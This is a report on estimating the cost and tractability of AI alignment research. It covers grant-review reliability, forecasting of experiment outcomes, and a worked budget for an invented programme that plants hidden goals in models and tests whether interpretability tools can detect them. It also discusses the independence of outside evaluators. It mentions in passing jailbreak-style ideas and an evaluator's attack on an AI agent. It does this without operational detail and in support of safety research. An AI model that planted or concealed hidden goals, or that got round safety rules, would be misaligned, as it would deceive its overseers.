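An estimator needs a plan to calculate a cost. The invented programme's $10 million comes from the pay of 12 people and the price of a specified number of GPU-hours. Survey respondents saw a short description of each area that didn't specify a team, experiments or models. They could therefore say whether $10 million sounded like enough, but couldn't calculate the figure.

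### How funders judge proposals now

Funders of alignment research combine applicants' budgets with their own staff's opinions. AISI asks shortlisted applicants for a detailed budget. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does much of its assessment in-house. Fellows placed there by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, process proposals and interview outside experts to help them write up possible projects' importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little others are doing about the problem) (MATS, *Coefficient Giving*). For a separate call worth $8 million to $10 million, on AI tools for better reasoning, Coefficient Giving assigned the evaluation to its own forecasting team.

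Staff review is quick, and a specialist on the staff may know more than an outside panel. But the cost figure still comes from the applicant, and unless staff write down what they expect a grant to achieve, nobody can check their judgement of tractability later.

Public funders rely more on outside reviewers and panels. Reviewers usually score an application separately, and at some funders they then meet to discuss it. Researchers have studied this kind of review for decades, so there is much more evidence on how well it works.

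### How far grant reviewers agree

If two reviewers give the same proposal very different scores, at least one of the scores is a poor guide to its quality. The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from the reviewers and the circumstances of the review. Researchers commonly call a correlation of 0.75 good.

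Individual reviewers get nowhere near that. According to Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, earlier studies found values of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At the Austrian value of 0.26, averaging four reviewers' scores gives a reliability of 0.58, and reaching 0.75 takes nine reviewers. If respondents to the IAPS survey were about as consistent as the Austrian reviewers, only three of its top 15 areas had enough raters. The respondents may have been less consistent, because they judged broad subjects instead of written proposals.

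Hesselberg and colleagues later analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Specialists chosen for their knowledge of a topic agreed with one another slightly less than general panel members did, although the researchers had predicted they would agree more. Only 3.1 percent of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers, so replacing a few eccentric ones wouldn't help much. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular application or had no identifiable cause.

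Reviewers are better at spotting weak applications than at choosing among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best. Expertise made no difference. The gap is partly an effect of the scale, because the best applications all scored close to the funding line, where a small difference in score could change the verdict. But a funder choosing among finalists has the same difficulty.

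Reviewers agree more closely in some systems. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in an EU fellowship scheme, where groups of about three experts scored each proposal independently and then met to reach a consensus. The independent scores already agreed closely, so the meetings can't fully explain the result. The proposals may also have been unusually good.

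### Whether good scores lead to good research

Agreement would be worth little if reviewers agreed on the wrong proposals. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that describes grant review as "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". They also cite another review that found little empirical evidence about the effects of grant review.

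Reviewers' judgement is hard to test, partly because nobody sees what the rejected projects would have achieved. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* used applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which received 2,063 and funded 227. Researchers could follow only those 227, all of which had scored well. Even if reviewers were excellent at rejecting bad projects, their scores might not predict which of the funded ones would do best.

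*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) avoids this problem by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers an AI research idea, written either by an expert or by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the researchers carried them out. Because reviewers' preferences didn't decide which ideas went ahead, the results also cover unpromising ideas.

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to work better than the experts'. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports average effectiveness scores of 6.00 for the AI's ideas and 4.83 for the experts'. After the experiments, the averages were 4.13 for the AI's and 4.78 for the experts', though the final difference could be due to chance. The reviewers had been roughly right about the experts' ideas but much too optimistic about the AI's, so an assessor should be careful with a well-written proposal that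 an AI system helped to produce.

### Predicting which AI ideas will work

Researchers have also tested how well experts predict the results of AI experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 experts pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety rules, and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of the 45 pairs, which came from fields including alignment, reasoning and AI agents.

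The experts' majority answer was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic raised this to 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts from the same answers, so the higher figure is partly due to luck. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

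The sample is so small that experts who can pick the better idea 60 percent of the time might have done this badly by chance. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each pair, and every idea had been good enough to appear in a published paper. Telling a good idea from a hopeless one should be easier. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of relying on experts to choose between two respectable agendas from short descriptions.

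An AI system that Wen and colleagues built did better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. The system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, and on 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 got only about half of the larger set right. The comparison was a little unfair to the AI systems, because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the order of the two ideas was reversed.

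By October 2026, the strongest models could make useful predictions without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing existing programs on eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. They had AI systems carry out the ideas and asked five models to predict the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. Some of these predictions may have been easy, because half of the ideas came from models that Bansal and colleagues had told to make the score worse.

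All five models underestimated the largest changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. This doesn't mean it was too pessimistic overall, because a sensible forecaster who can't tell which ideas will do exceptionally well predicts moderate results for all of them and so underestimates the few that do. The reported figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8. A funder who picks the idea with the highest forecast should therefore expect somewhat less than the forecast.

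People have underestimated AI progress too. Most of those who made predictions for the study by Kirgis and colleagues wrongly expected the AI agents to get stuck on the engineering. Experts who make the same mistake will rate engineering-heavy agendas as less tractable than they are.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, given the earlier results in each series. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the highest that random variation allows. No people took this test, but 24 human experts competed with models at choosing which experiments to run on eight research problems. Opus 5.5 matched the best human results with less than half the computing time.

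These problems suited the models because every experiment produced a clear score. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn ran two models again without telling them how their work would be scored. Both models were roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. Alignment agendas can run for years without an agreed score, so the models' success on these problems is only weak evidence that they could judge an agenda.

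Reading more doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. In *rTaste* (2026), six models proposed small language-processing experiments and predicted whether each would succeed. Their own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage over a copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the experimental plans. Training on past results may be more useful, though alignment has few finished programmes to train on. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models trained on the outcomes of earlier ideas matched or beat leading models at comparing new ones.

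### Asking better questions

A funder can learn more from experts by asking them to predict specific results than by asking whether interpretability is tractable. For the invented programme, it could ask whether at least 36 of the 40 planted goals will survive safety training, which is the first decision point, and then whether the people using the tools will identify at least 21 of the 30 goals in the blind trials. It would know both answers within two years.

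Clearer questions should also reduce disagreement a little. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that respondents agreed most about areas with concrete aims, and Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured reviews, though they expect only small gains. But narrow questions alone won't make experts accurate. Wen and colleagues asked experts a very narrow question, and they still did no better than chance. Asking a narrow question made their errors visible, which a general rating from 1 to 5 would not have done.

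The experts should answer with probabilities, so that a funder can score them. The Brier score for one forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives the tools an 80 percent chance of passing the blind trials and another gives 50 percent. If the tools pass, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.25. If they fail, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.25. Overconfidence therefore leads to worse scores, and an expert who always answers 50 percent never does better than 0.25.

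One programme has too few results to show who is a good forecaster. A funder with 40 grants could ask its regular reviewers three questions about each grant, which would give it 120 forecasts to score per reviewer. Over several years, it could give more weight to the reviewers with the best records.

The Federation of American Scientists and the forecasting site Metaculus have tried something similar with science proposals. Metaculus' *FRO Casting* describes a tournament with 30 questions about five proposed research organisations in the life sciences. Subject experts, three professional forecasters and the site's users took part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* (2024) argues that grantmakers would find the method easy to use. That is encouraging, but an easy method can still be inaccurate, and forecasts about unfunded projects can't be scored.

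Experts should also say whether they think anyone could predict the result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested human experts and AI models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts got about 20 percent right overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the results they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The AI models, which were older than the ones Bansal and colleagues tested, got about 20 percent right however predictable they considered the result. If most experts say that nobody could predict a result in alignment research, the funder would do better to pay for a small pilot than to ask more experts.

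Finally, some of the raters should come from outside the agenda, such as statisticians or machine learning researchers who use rival methods. Interpretability researchers can explain to them how the tools work and which experiments are hard, much as panel members explained telescopes to Aerospace. The outsiders should see the evidence on the four tests of progress, including any failed replications, before they give a probability. The studies of grant review suggest that using fewer specialists wouldn't reduce agreement among raters, although outsiders could still miss technical problems.

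A funder could use AI forecasts as an additional opinion. Bansal and colleagues found that models didn't rate their own ideas more favourably than other models rated them, whereas grant applicants may favour their own proposals. But a model may reproduce the views in the papers it was trained on, and its developer may have an interest in the result.

With about nine raters, the funder can also compare the answers of people who work on the agenda with those of people who don't. If interpretability researchers give the programme an 80 percent chance of passing and outsiders give it 40 percent, the disagreement is the most useful thing the funder has learned, and averaging the two would hide it. The funder should first ask both groups what they expect to go wrong.

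## What would a complete assessment of one agenda look like, with numbers?

When a funder asks experts what they expect to go wrong, an assessor can estimate how much those problems would cost. The invented programme's proponents want $10 million, of which $9 million would pay for 12 people over three years and $1 million for compute. That would be enough if everyone started on time and each stage worked at the first attempt. The assessor wants to know what the programme would cost with a normal amount of delay and failure, assuming for now that it passes both decision points and runs to the end.

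### Adding the threats

The full team costs $250,000 a month, so an assessor can price a delay by estimating its length.

If the grant starts only once both leads have signed, the main hiring risk is a delay in recruiting the three autoencoder engineers, who come from a very small field. In year 1 they should be writing and testing their software while two colleagues build the test models. If they arrive five months late, stage 1 can still finish on time, but stage 2 starts five months late. That delay would cost $1.25 million and save about $0.3 million in salaries, for a net cost of about $0.9 million.

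The blind trials may also need repeating, because they are inconclusive if the people using the tools find between 15 and 20 of the 30 planted goals. If people using the tools would find 60 percent of such goals in the long run, the chance of an inconclusive result is about 73 percent. A second round would take another 30 weeks and cost $1.7 million in staff time. The assessor adds $0.6 million for adjusting the autoencoders, since a poor fit to the altered models is one likely reason for an inconclusive result. Compute for building and studying 60 new models adds a little more, bringing the total to $2.4 million.

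In stage 3 the team needs a company's model. If the company signs six months late, the wait costs $1.5 million. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar delay in a project to repeat well-known cancer experiments. The original researchers agreed to share a piece of engineered DNA, but after more than a year the legal agreement still wasn't final. The biologists made the DNA themselves, which took extra time and money, but an alignment team can't make its own copy of a company's model.

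Finally, the team may have to change its method. Interpretability tools have changed so quickly since 2024 that a programme starting with autoencoders could easily reach stage 3 with a tool that is outdated or fails on a larger model. The assessor allows $3.2 million to build and test a replacement, which covers a year of staff time and $0.2 million for compute.

| Millions of dollars | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
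|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Compute | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Threat: late hiring | – | 0.9 | – | 0.9 |
| Threat: repeated blind trials | – | 2.4 | – | 2.4 |
| Threat: delayed access | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Threat: change of method | – | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| **Total** | **3.0** | **7.0** | **8.0** | **18.0** |

The threats also add 30 months, so the programme would take five and a half years instead of three.

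The assessor judges $18 million to be the median, meaning the final cost is as likely to be above it as below. The four problems probably won't all happen at full size, but others could arise, such as having to pay the leads more or train separate autoencoders for every altered model. Still, an 80 percent increase is large, given that Aerospace's totals for the three missions of 2010 averaged 55 percent above NASA's.

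The change of method is the largest threat and the easiest to dispute. Of the 76 cancer experiments that Errington and colleagues started, 51 needed changes to a plan that reviewers had approved, but only 13 needed strong or extreme changes. A full year may therefore be too much, although interpretability tools have recently changed faster than most laboratory methods. Without this threat, the median would be $14.8 million.

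### Turning the median into an S-curve

A funder also needs to know how far the cost might be from the median. The cost can't fall below zero but could reach $40 million or more, so the distribution should extend further above the median than below it. A lognormal distribution has this shape. It treats errors as multiplicative, so the cost is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it.

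Besides the median, the curve needs only a spread, which sets how large the errors usually are. The assessor assumes a spread of 0.6. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 0.6 gives about 1.8, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the cost will fall between the median divided by 1.8 and the median multiplied by 1.8, or between $10 million and $33 million.

The budget for any other probability comes from

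budget = median × exp(z × spread)

where exp means "e to the power of" and z comes from a standard table for the bell curve. For a 70 percent chance, z is 0.524. The 70th-percentile estimate is therefore 18 × exp(0.524 × 0.6), or about $24.7 million.

The assessor can also run the calculation backwards to find the proponents' chance of staying within $10 million. The natural logarithm of 10 ÷ 18 is −0.588, and dividing it by 0.6 gives a z of −0.98. About 16 percent of a bell curve is below that point, so a funder who set aside $10 million would have roughly a one in six chance that the money would cover all three stages.

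The spread of 0.6 is an assumption, not a measurement from alignment projects. Changing it gives these results:

| Spread | Chance that $10 million is enough | 70th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5% | $21.1 million | $26.4 million |
| 0.6 | 16% | $24.7 million | $38.8 million |
| 0.9 | 26% | $28.9 million | $57.0 million |

The 70th percentile changes fairly little, but the 90th more than doubles. A larger spread also raises the proponents' chance of staying within $10 million, because an assessor who is less sure of the cost must give more probability to very low costs as well as very high ones. A funder who looked only at that chance could mistake the assessor's uncertainty for evidence of a lower cost.

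The median matters at least as much as the spread. Without the change-of-method threat, the 70th percentile falls to $20.3 million, a bigger change than halving the spread would make.

### Looking for a reference class

An assessor would ideally take the spread from a reference class, a set of finished projects similar enough to the new one. The best old data come from the military. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) compares the earliest and latest available cost estimates for 22 types of aircraft and missile, which technical experts had sorted by how big an advance each attempted. In the table below, a growth factor of 2 means the cost doubled. The spreads are calculated from the second set of factors.

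| Technical advance | Projects | Average growth factor (two sets) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 and 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 and 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 and 3.4 | 0.9 |

There are two sets because two analysts separately adjusted the same data for inflation and for changes in the number of units built. Their growth factors for one missile were 14.7 and 6.4, so even measured cost growth can depend heavily on who measures it.

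The medium projects match the assessment surprisingly well, since $18 million is 1.8 times the request and the spread is the same. But with only six projects, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. The figures also cover the cost of producing equipment rather than developing it, although Marshall and Meckling say development costs behaved similarly.

An assessor could also argue that finding hidden goals in AI models is a large advance. A lognormal curve fitted to the large projects has a median of 2.5 times the first estimate. For the $10 million request, this gives a median of about $25 million and a 70th percentile of about $40 million. The choice between "medium" and "large" is a matter of opinion, yet it matters more than any of the threats.

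Later military data suggest a similar spread. In *Distribution Comparisons of EAC Cost Growth*, Marquis, White and colleagues examined cost growth in the separate work elements of about 60 US aircraft development programmes. They found that a lognormal curve fitted slightly better than the alternatives, and the variation they report corresponds to a spread of about 0.7. Overruns and savings in different elements partly cancel out, so the spread for a whole programme could be smaller. The curve fitted worst at the high end, which is a reason to distrust the 90th percentiles above.

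Technology development at NASA is closer to research, because it often starts from an idea that may not work. *Advanced Estimating Methodologies for Conceptual-Stage Development* (Alexander, 2023) uses a NASA database of nearly 3,000 such projects. On its fitted curve for moderately difficult projects, half cost less than $12.9 million and a fifth cost more than $42.6 million. This implies a spread of 1.4, but that figure measures how much projects differ from one another. For the S-curve, the assessor needs to know how far each project's final cost was from its own estimate.

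The database was also hard to build. *Technology Estimating* (Cole, Reeves and colleagues, 2013) describes how NASA's team filled in forms from old technical papers and asked the projects' managers to check them. About 31 percent had responded after six months. The papers didn't report staffing, so the team guessed it from the number of authors. It gave up recording risks because it expected to find little or no usable data.

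Ordinary machine-learning projects would better match the programme's engineering. An AI company could compare the GPU-hours and months its teams planned with what they used. But many of those projects aim to raise a known score, so they may be a poor guide to the time needed to settle an open question. Past safety grants are the closest match in both people and subject. The Alignment Project's grants, for example, come with plans and milestones that an assessor could later compare with the results. If 40 comparable programmes had finished and their measured spread was 0.6, the true spread would probably be between 0.5 and 0.8.

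### When research shrinks instead of overrunning

Cost growth is a less reliable sign of trouble in research grants than in military contracts. Marshall and Meckling found that weapons usually came close to their promised performance, while costs rose and schedules slipped. A research grant is normally a fixed sum, so a team in trouble is more likely to do fewer experiments, and its accounts would show no cost growth.

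The cancer project is an extreme example. Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and finished 50 from 23 papers, at a final cost of about $53,000 per experiment. A funder who had paid for all 193 would have spent almost four times as much per finished experiment as planned, even if nothing had gone over budget. The studies that reached publication took 197 weeks on average, including 90 weeks from the start of experiments to the final data. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, the team began laboratory work on four papers but stopped without any experimental outcome.

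Repeating other people's biology experiments has problems that alignment research avoids. Software is easier to copy than a mouse tumour, and the invented programme's team designs its own experiments. But the biologists were following methods that had supposedly worked before.

Clinical trials provide a larger sample. *Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 388 publicly funded trials, nearly all in the UK. About 63 percent recruited as many patients as their final target required, but a third of those needed extra time. The 63 percent figure overstates how well trials met their original targets, because 30 percent of all the trials changed their target along the way, usually lowering it. Jacques and colleagues also cite two earlier reviews, in which 54 percent of trials from 1994 to 2002 and 32 percent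 of a later group had extensions.

These figures suggest that an assessor should expect frequent delays, but they don't show how long a delay lasts. They also show why records of alignment grants should include the planned and finished experiments as well as the money. If the invented programme spent exactly $10 million but tested 30 models instead of 60, it would be on budget, but its answer would be much less certain.

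### What the funder should expect to spend

The $18 million is the cost of running all three stages. Most of the time the funder won't pay it, because the programme stops if it fails a decision point. Suppose the planted goals have a 50 percent chance of surviving safety training well enough to pass the first decision point. If they do, the tools have a 40 percent chance of passing the blind trials. The funder always pays for stage 1, pays for stage 2 half the time, and pays for stage 3 in 50 percent × 40 percent, or 20 percent, of cases:

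3 + (0.5 × 7) + (0.2 × 8) = $8.1 million

The expected cost is $8.1 million, averaged over three possible outcomes: a 50 percent chance of spending $3 million, a 30 percent chance of spending $10 million and a 20 percent chance of spending $18 million. The funder still needs access to the full $18 million, or it may have to abandon the work just after the tools have passed their tests.

The $8.1 million is also slightly too low, because it uses the median cost of each stage. With a spread of 0.6, a few very expensive outcomes raise the average to about 20 percent above the median. If every stage has this spread, expected spending is $9.7 million.

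A 20 percent chance of passing both decision points would put the programme in the hardest category on the scale used in NASA's database, which is for projects that need "a fundamental breakthrough". An assessor who thinks that description is too pessimistic should assign a higher probability.

The order of the tests also affects expected spending. If the first decision point had the 40 percent chance and the second had the 50 percent chance, the overall chance would still be 20 percent, but expected spending would fall to $7.4 million. Failing early costs less, so a team should run its riskiest test first whenever it can.

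The chances also affect how the programme compares with others. Suppose a rival agenda, for monitoring AI agents, needs $5 million for a first stage. It has a 20 percent chance of passing that stage, after which it needs another $10 million. Its expected spending is $7 million. Dividing by the chance of passing gives $35 million for each success, if a funder backed many programmes like it. The same calculation for the invented programme gives 8.1 ÷ 0.2, or $40.5 million, so the rival looks better. But small changes in the chances reverse the ranking:

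| Invented programme's two chances | Rival's chance | Invented programme, cost per success | Rival, cost per success | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 20% | $40.5 million | $35.0 million | Rival |
| 60% and 50% | 20% | $32.0 million | $35.0 million | Invented programme |
| 50% and 40% | 15% | $40.5 million | $43.3 million | Invented programme |
| 50% and 30% | 15% | $51.3 million | $43.3 million | Rival |

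Experts can't reliably tell a 15 percent chance from a 20 percent one, so these figures give the funder no good reason to prefer either agenda. It could pay for a small pilot of each, or fund both first stages for $8 million. The comparison also assumes the two successes would be equally useful. If one would do far more to make AI systems safe, that could easily outweigh the difference in cost.

### The summary page

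The funder would receive a table like the one below. "Measured" means someone observed the fact or price, "inferred" means the assessor calculated it from evidence or from the plan, and "guessed" means it depends mainly on judgement. A calculation that relies heavily on a guess is also labelled "guessed".

| Item | Assessor's finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price of an H100 chip | $4.50 an hour in October 2026 | Measured |
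| Agreement for access to a company's model | None signed | Measured |
| Staff, as planned | $9 million | Inferred from 12 posts and an assumed average cost |
| Compute for stages 1 and 2, as planned | $0.65 million | Inferred from the planned runs |
| People working on sparse coding | 50 to 100 | Inferred from public information |
| Threat: late hiring | $0.9 million | Guessed |
| Threat: repeated blind trials | $2.4 million | Guessed |
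| Threat: delayed access | $1.5 million | Guessed |
| Threat: change of method | $3.2 million | Guessed |
| Median cost of all three stages | $18 million | Guessed, because threats make up $8 million of it |
| Time needed for all three stages | 5.5 years | Guessed |
| Spread | 0.6 | Guessed, with weak support from military projects |
| 70th-percentile estimate | $24.7 million, or $21.1 million to $28.9 million with other spreads | Guessed |
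| Chance that $10 million is enough for all three stages | 16%, or 2.5% to 26% with other spreads | Guessed |
| Cost of reaching the first decision point | $3 million | Inferred from the staffing plan |
| Chance of passing the first decision point | 50% | Guessed |
| Chance of then passing the blind trials | 40% | Guessed |
| Expected spending | $8.1 million, or $9.7 million allowing for very expensive outcomes | Guessed |
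| Readiness of the method if it passes the blind trials | Level 2 of 5 | Inferred from the design of the trials |
| Effect on the safety of AI systems | No estimate | Outside the cost assessment |

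## Who could do the assessment, and how would it be kept independent and current?

Twelve of the 20 entries on the funder's summary page are guesses, so it matters who makes them. A good assessor would understand both AI research and cost estimation, have access to figures that companies usually keep secret, and have nothing to gain from the answer. No existing organisation seems to meet all three conditions.

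| Assessor | Expertise | Access to company data | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor under a national academy | Strong on costs, weak on AI | None unless companies agree | Few financial ties, but its advisers come from the field |
| Government institute | Strong on testing AI models | Good for some models, under voluntary agreements | The UK institute also funds alignment research |
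| Non-profit evaluator | Strong on AI, little experience of costing | The best at present, for a few groups | Donors and former colleagues at AI companies |
| Panel hired by several funders | Depends on whom the funders hire | Only what applicants supply | The funders may already have backed the agenda |

### Four possible assessors

The academy model has worked for astronomy partly because Aerospace answered to neither the astronomers nor NASA. For alignment, the academy could hire a firm of cost analysts and have AI researchers explain the experiments to them. But AI companies wouldn't have to answer the firm's questions, and the academy would have to work much faster than a survey committee does.

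The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already have staff who can test advanced models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security holes in the company's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack on them that worked about half the time. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave AISI internal policy documents and versions of its models with some protections removed for tests of biological misuse. This was security testing under a voluntary agreement, and OpenAI might be less willing to show either institute a research budget. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, so it couldn't independently assess its own grants, but CAISI could.

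Non-profit evaluators probably know the most about how current AI systems fail. METR, which tests advanced models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and has published its approach to protecting confidential information. Funding is a harder problem for some of these groups. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees donated 32 percent of the evaluator's revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6 percent. The donations came without conditions, and Transluce took nothing from the companies themselves. Still, it would struggle to look impartial if it estimated the cost of research at either company. It also does its own research on AI oversight, so it could end up assessing a rival.

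A panel paid by several funders is the easiest to set up, and no single funder can dictate the result. But if the funders choose its members, they may pick people who already share their views.

The most workable arrangement is probably for several funders to pay into a common fund, which a national academy or a university would use to hire cost analysts and technical advisers. To confirm particular company figures, the analysts would ask an institute or non-profit that already works with the company. The funders would save money by sharing the work, and no single funder could pick an assessor known to favour a particular programme.

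### Why independence is harder than in astronomy

Aerospace's engineers price telescopes but don't compete to use them. In alignment, the people who best understand a programme often work on it, on a rival, or for a company that might use the results. Suppose 100 people work on sparse coding, the top of the estimated range. If 60 of them work for AI companies or take money from the funder, and half of the others have recently written a paper with one of the proponents, only 20 are left, and some of those will be too busy.

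The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few outside groups can do rigorous and secure assessments. Many of these groups are also connected. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that a METR board member used to advise Transluce, and that the head of another group, Guidelight, had worked for both OpenAI and a charitable funder of AI research. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic, and a past job doesn't prove bias. But an assessor would most like to hire people who know both the companies and the funders.

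The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 such groups, has a standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also soften a report in the hope that the company will invite it back. A cost assessor would have the same problem if one funder or company provided most of its work.

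The Forum's own open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on their findings. A funder could adopt those conditions and add some for cost assessors:

- They hold no shares in AI companies and no grants for the agenda or a direct rival.
- They disclose jobs, consulting and joint papers from the past three years, and any current talks about a job.
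- They don't work for the proponents for a year afterwards.
- The academy or university assigns them to programmes and pays a fixed fee.

These rules work better against financial interests than against friendship or belief. Someone who has spent five years on interpretability may sincerely overrate it. The cost analysts should therefore decide the final figures, with the specialists advising them. Stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of specialists, so the funder will have to settle for disclosure from some advisers.

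### What the embedded evaluators can see

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. By 15 October six METR employees had offices, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly.

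The METR team might be able to see what a safety project costs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls compute and training information too commercially sensitive to publish, but gives this as a reason to show evaluators more. Reuters mentions only three exclusions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. However, a cost assessor would need the architecture to price the autoencoders for stage 3. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share the architecture, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

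METR might still be unable to pass on a figure. Its task is to assess risk, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic's other evaluators are less suitable. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That seems to conflict with the Forum's condition about other business.

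OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November for pilots with narrower subjects. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, thezvi reports. None of the pilots covers research costs. Goodfire, one of the four, would be a poor choice for the invented programme in any case, because it sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in how they perform.

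Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve team members and can withhold information from Apollo to protect its own intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but others have made similar complaints. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

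A cost assessor may not need a company's confidential compute totals. Once a safety project ends, the company could report the GPU-hours used divided by the GPU-hours planned. A ratio of 1.8 helps the assessor estimate how widely actual use varies from plans, whether the project used 10,000 GPU-hours or 10 million. An embedded evaluator could check the figures if the company agreed. The company should report every project it started in a given year, including those it cancelled, because otherwise it could report only the ones that went well.

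Legally required audits might later make such checks routine. From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits will cover compliance with the law, but an auditor already inside the company could also confirm a few ratios at little extra cost.

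### What an assessment would cost

Astronomy offers no cost figure to use as a benchmark. The National Research Council described the 2010 evaluations in detail but didn't give their cost, and neither did Persinger. The best clue is that Aerospace gave each large-mission team 400 hours of advice before the 2020 survey. A full evaluation would have been additional work.

The price therefore has to be estimated from the work involved. The table below gives an estimate for the invented programme, based on the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers, plus 50% for overheads.

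| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build the cost model and S-curve | 240 | $54,000 |
| Check the experiments and the evidence so far | 160 | $36,000 |
| Get forecasts from nine raters, one day each | 72 | $16,200 |
| Check conflicts, question the team, write and review the report | 120 | $27,000 |
| Train autoencoders for two layers as a test | – | $5,000 |
| Update the estimate twice | 280 | $63,000 |
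| **Total** | **872** | **$201,200** |

The hours are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. At $200,000, the assessment would cost 2 percent of the $10 million request. A smaller programme would need most of the same work, so below some size the assessment isn't worth doing.

Suppose an assessment changes one funding decision in ten, and each change is worth 40 percent of the grant, perhaps because the funder avoids a stage that would have failed. The assessment is then worth an average of 4 percent of the grant, and it pays for itself on grants of at least $5 million. That threshold rises to $10 million if the assessment changes one decision in 20 and falls to $2.5 million if it changes one in five.

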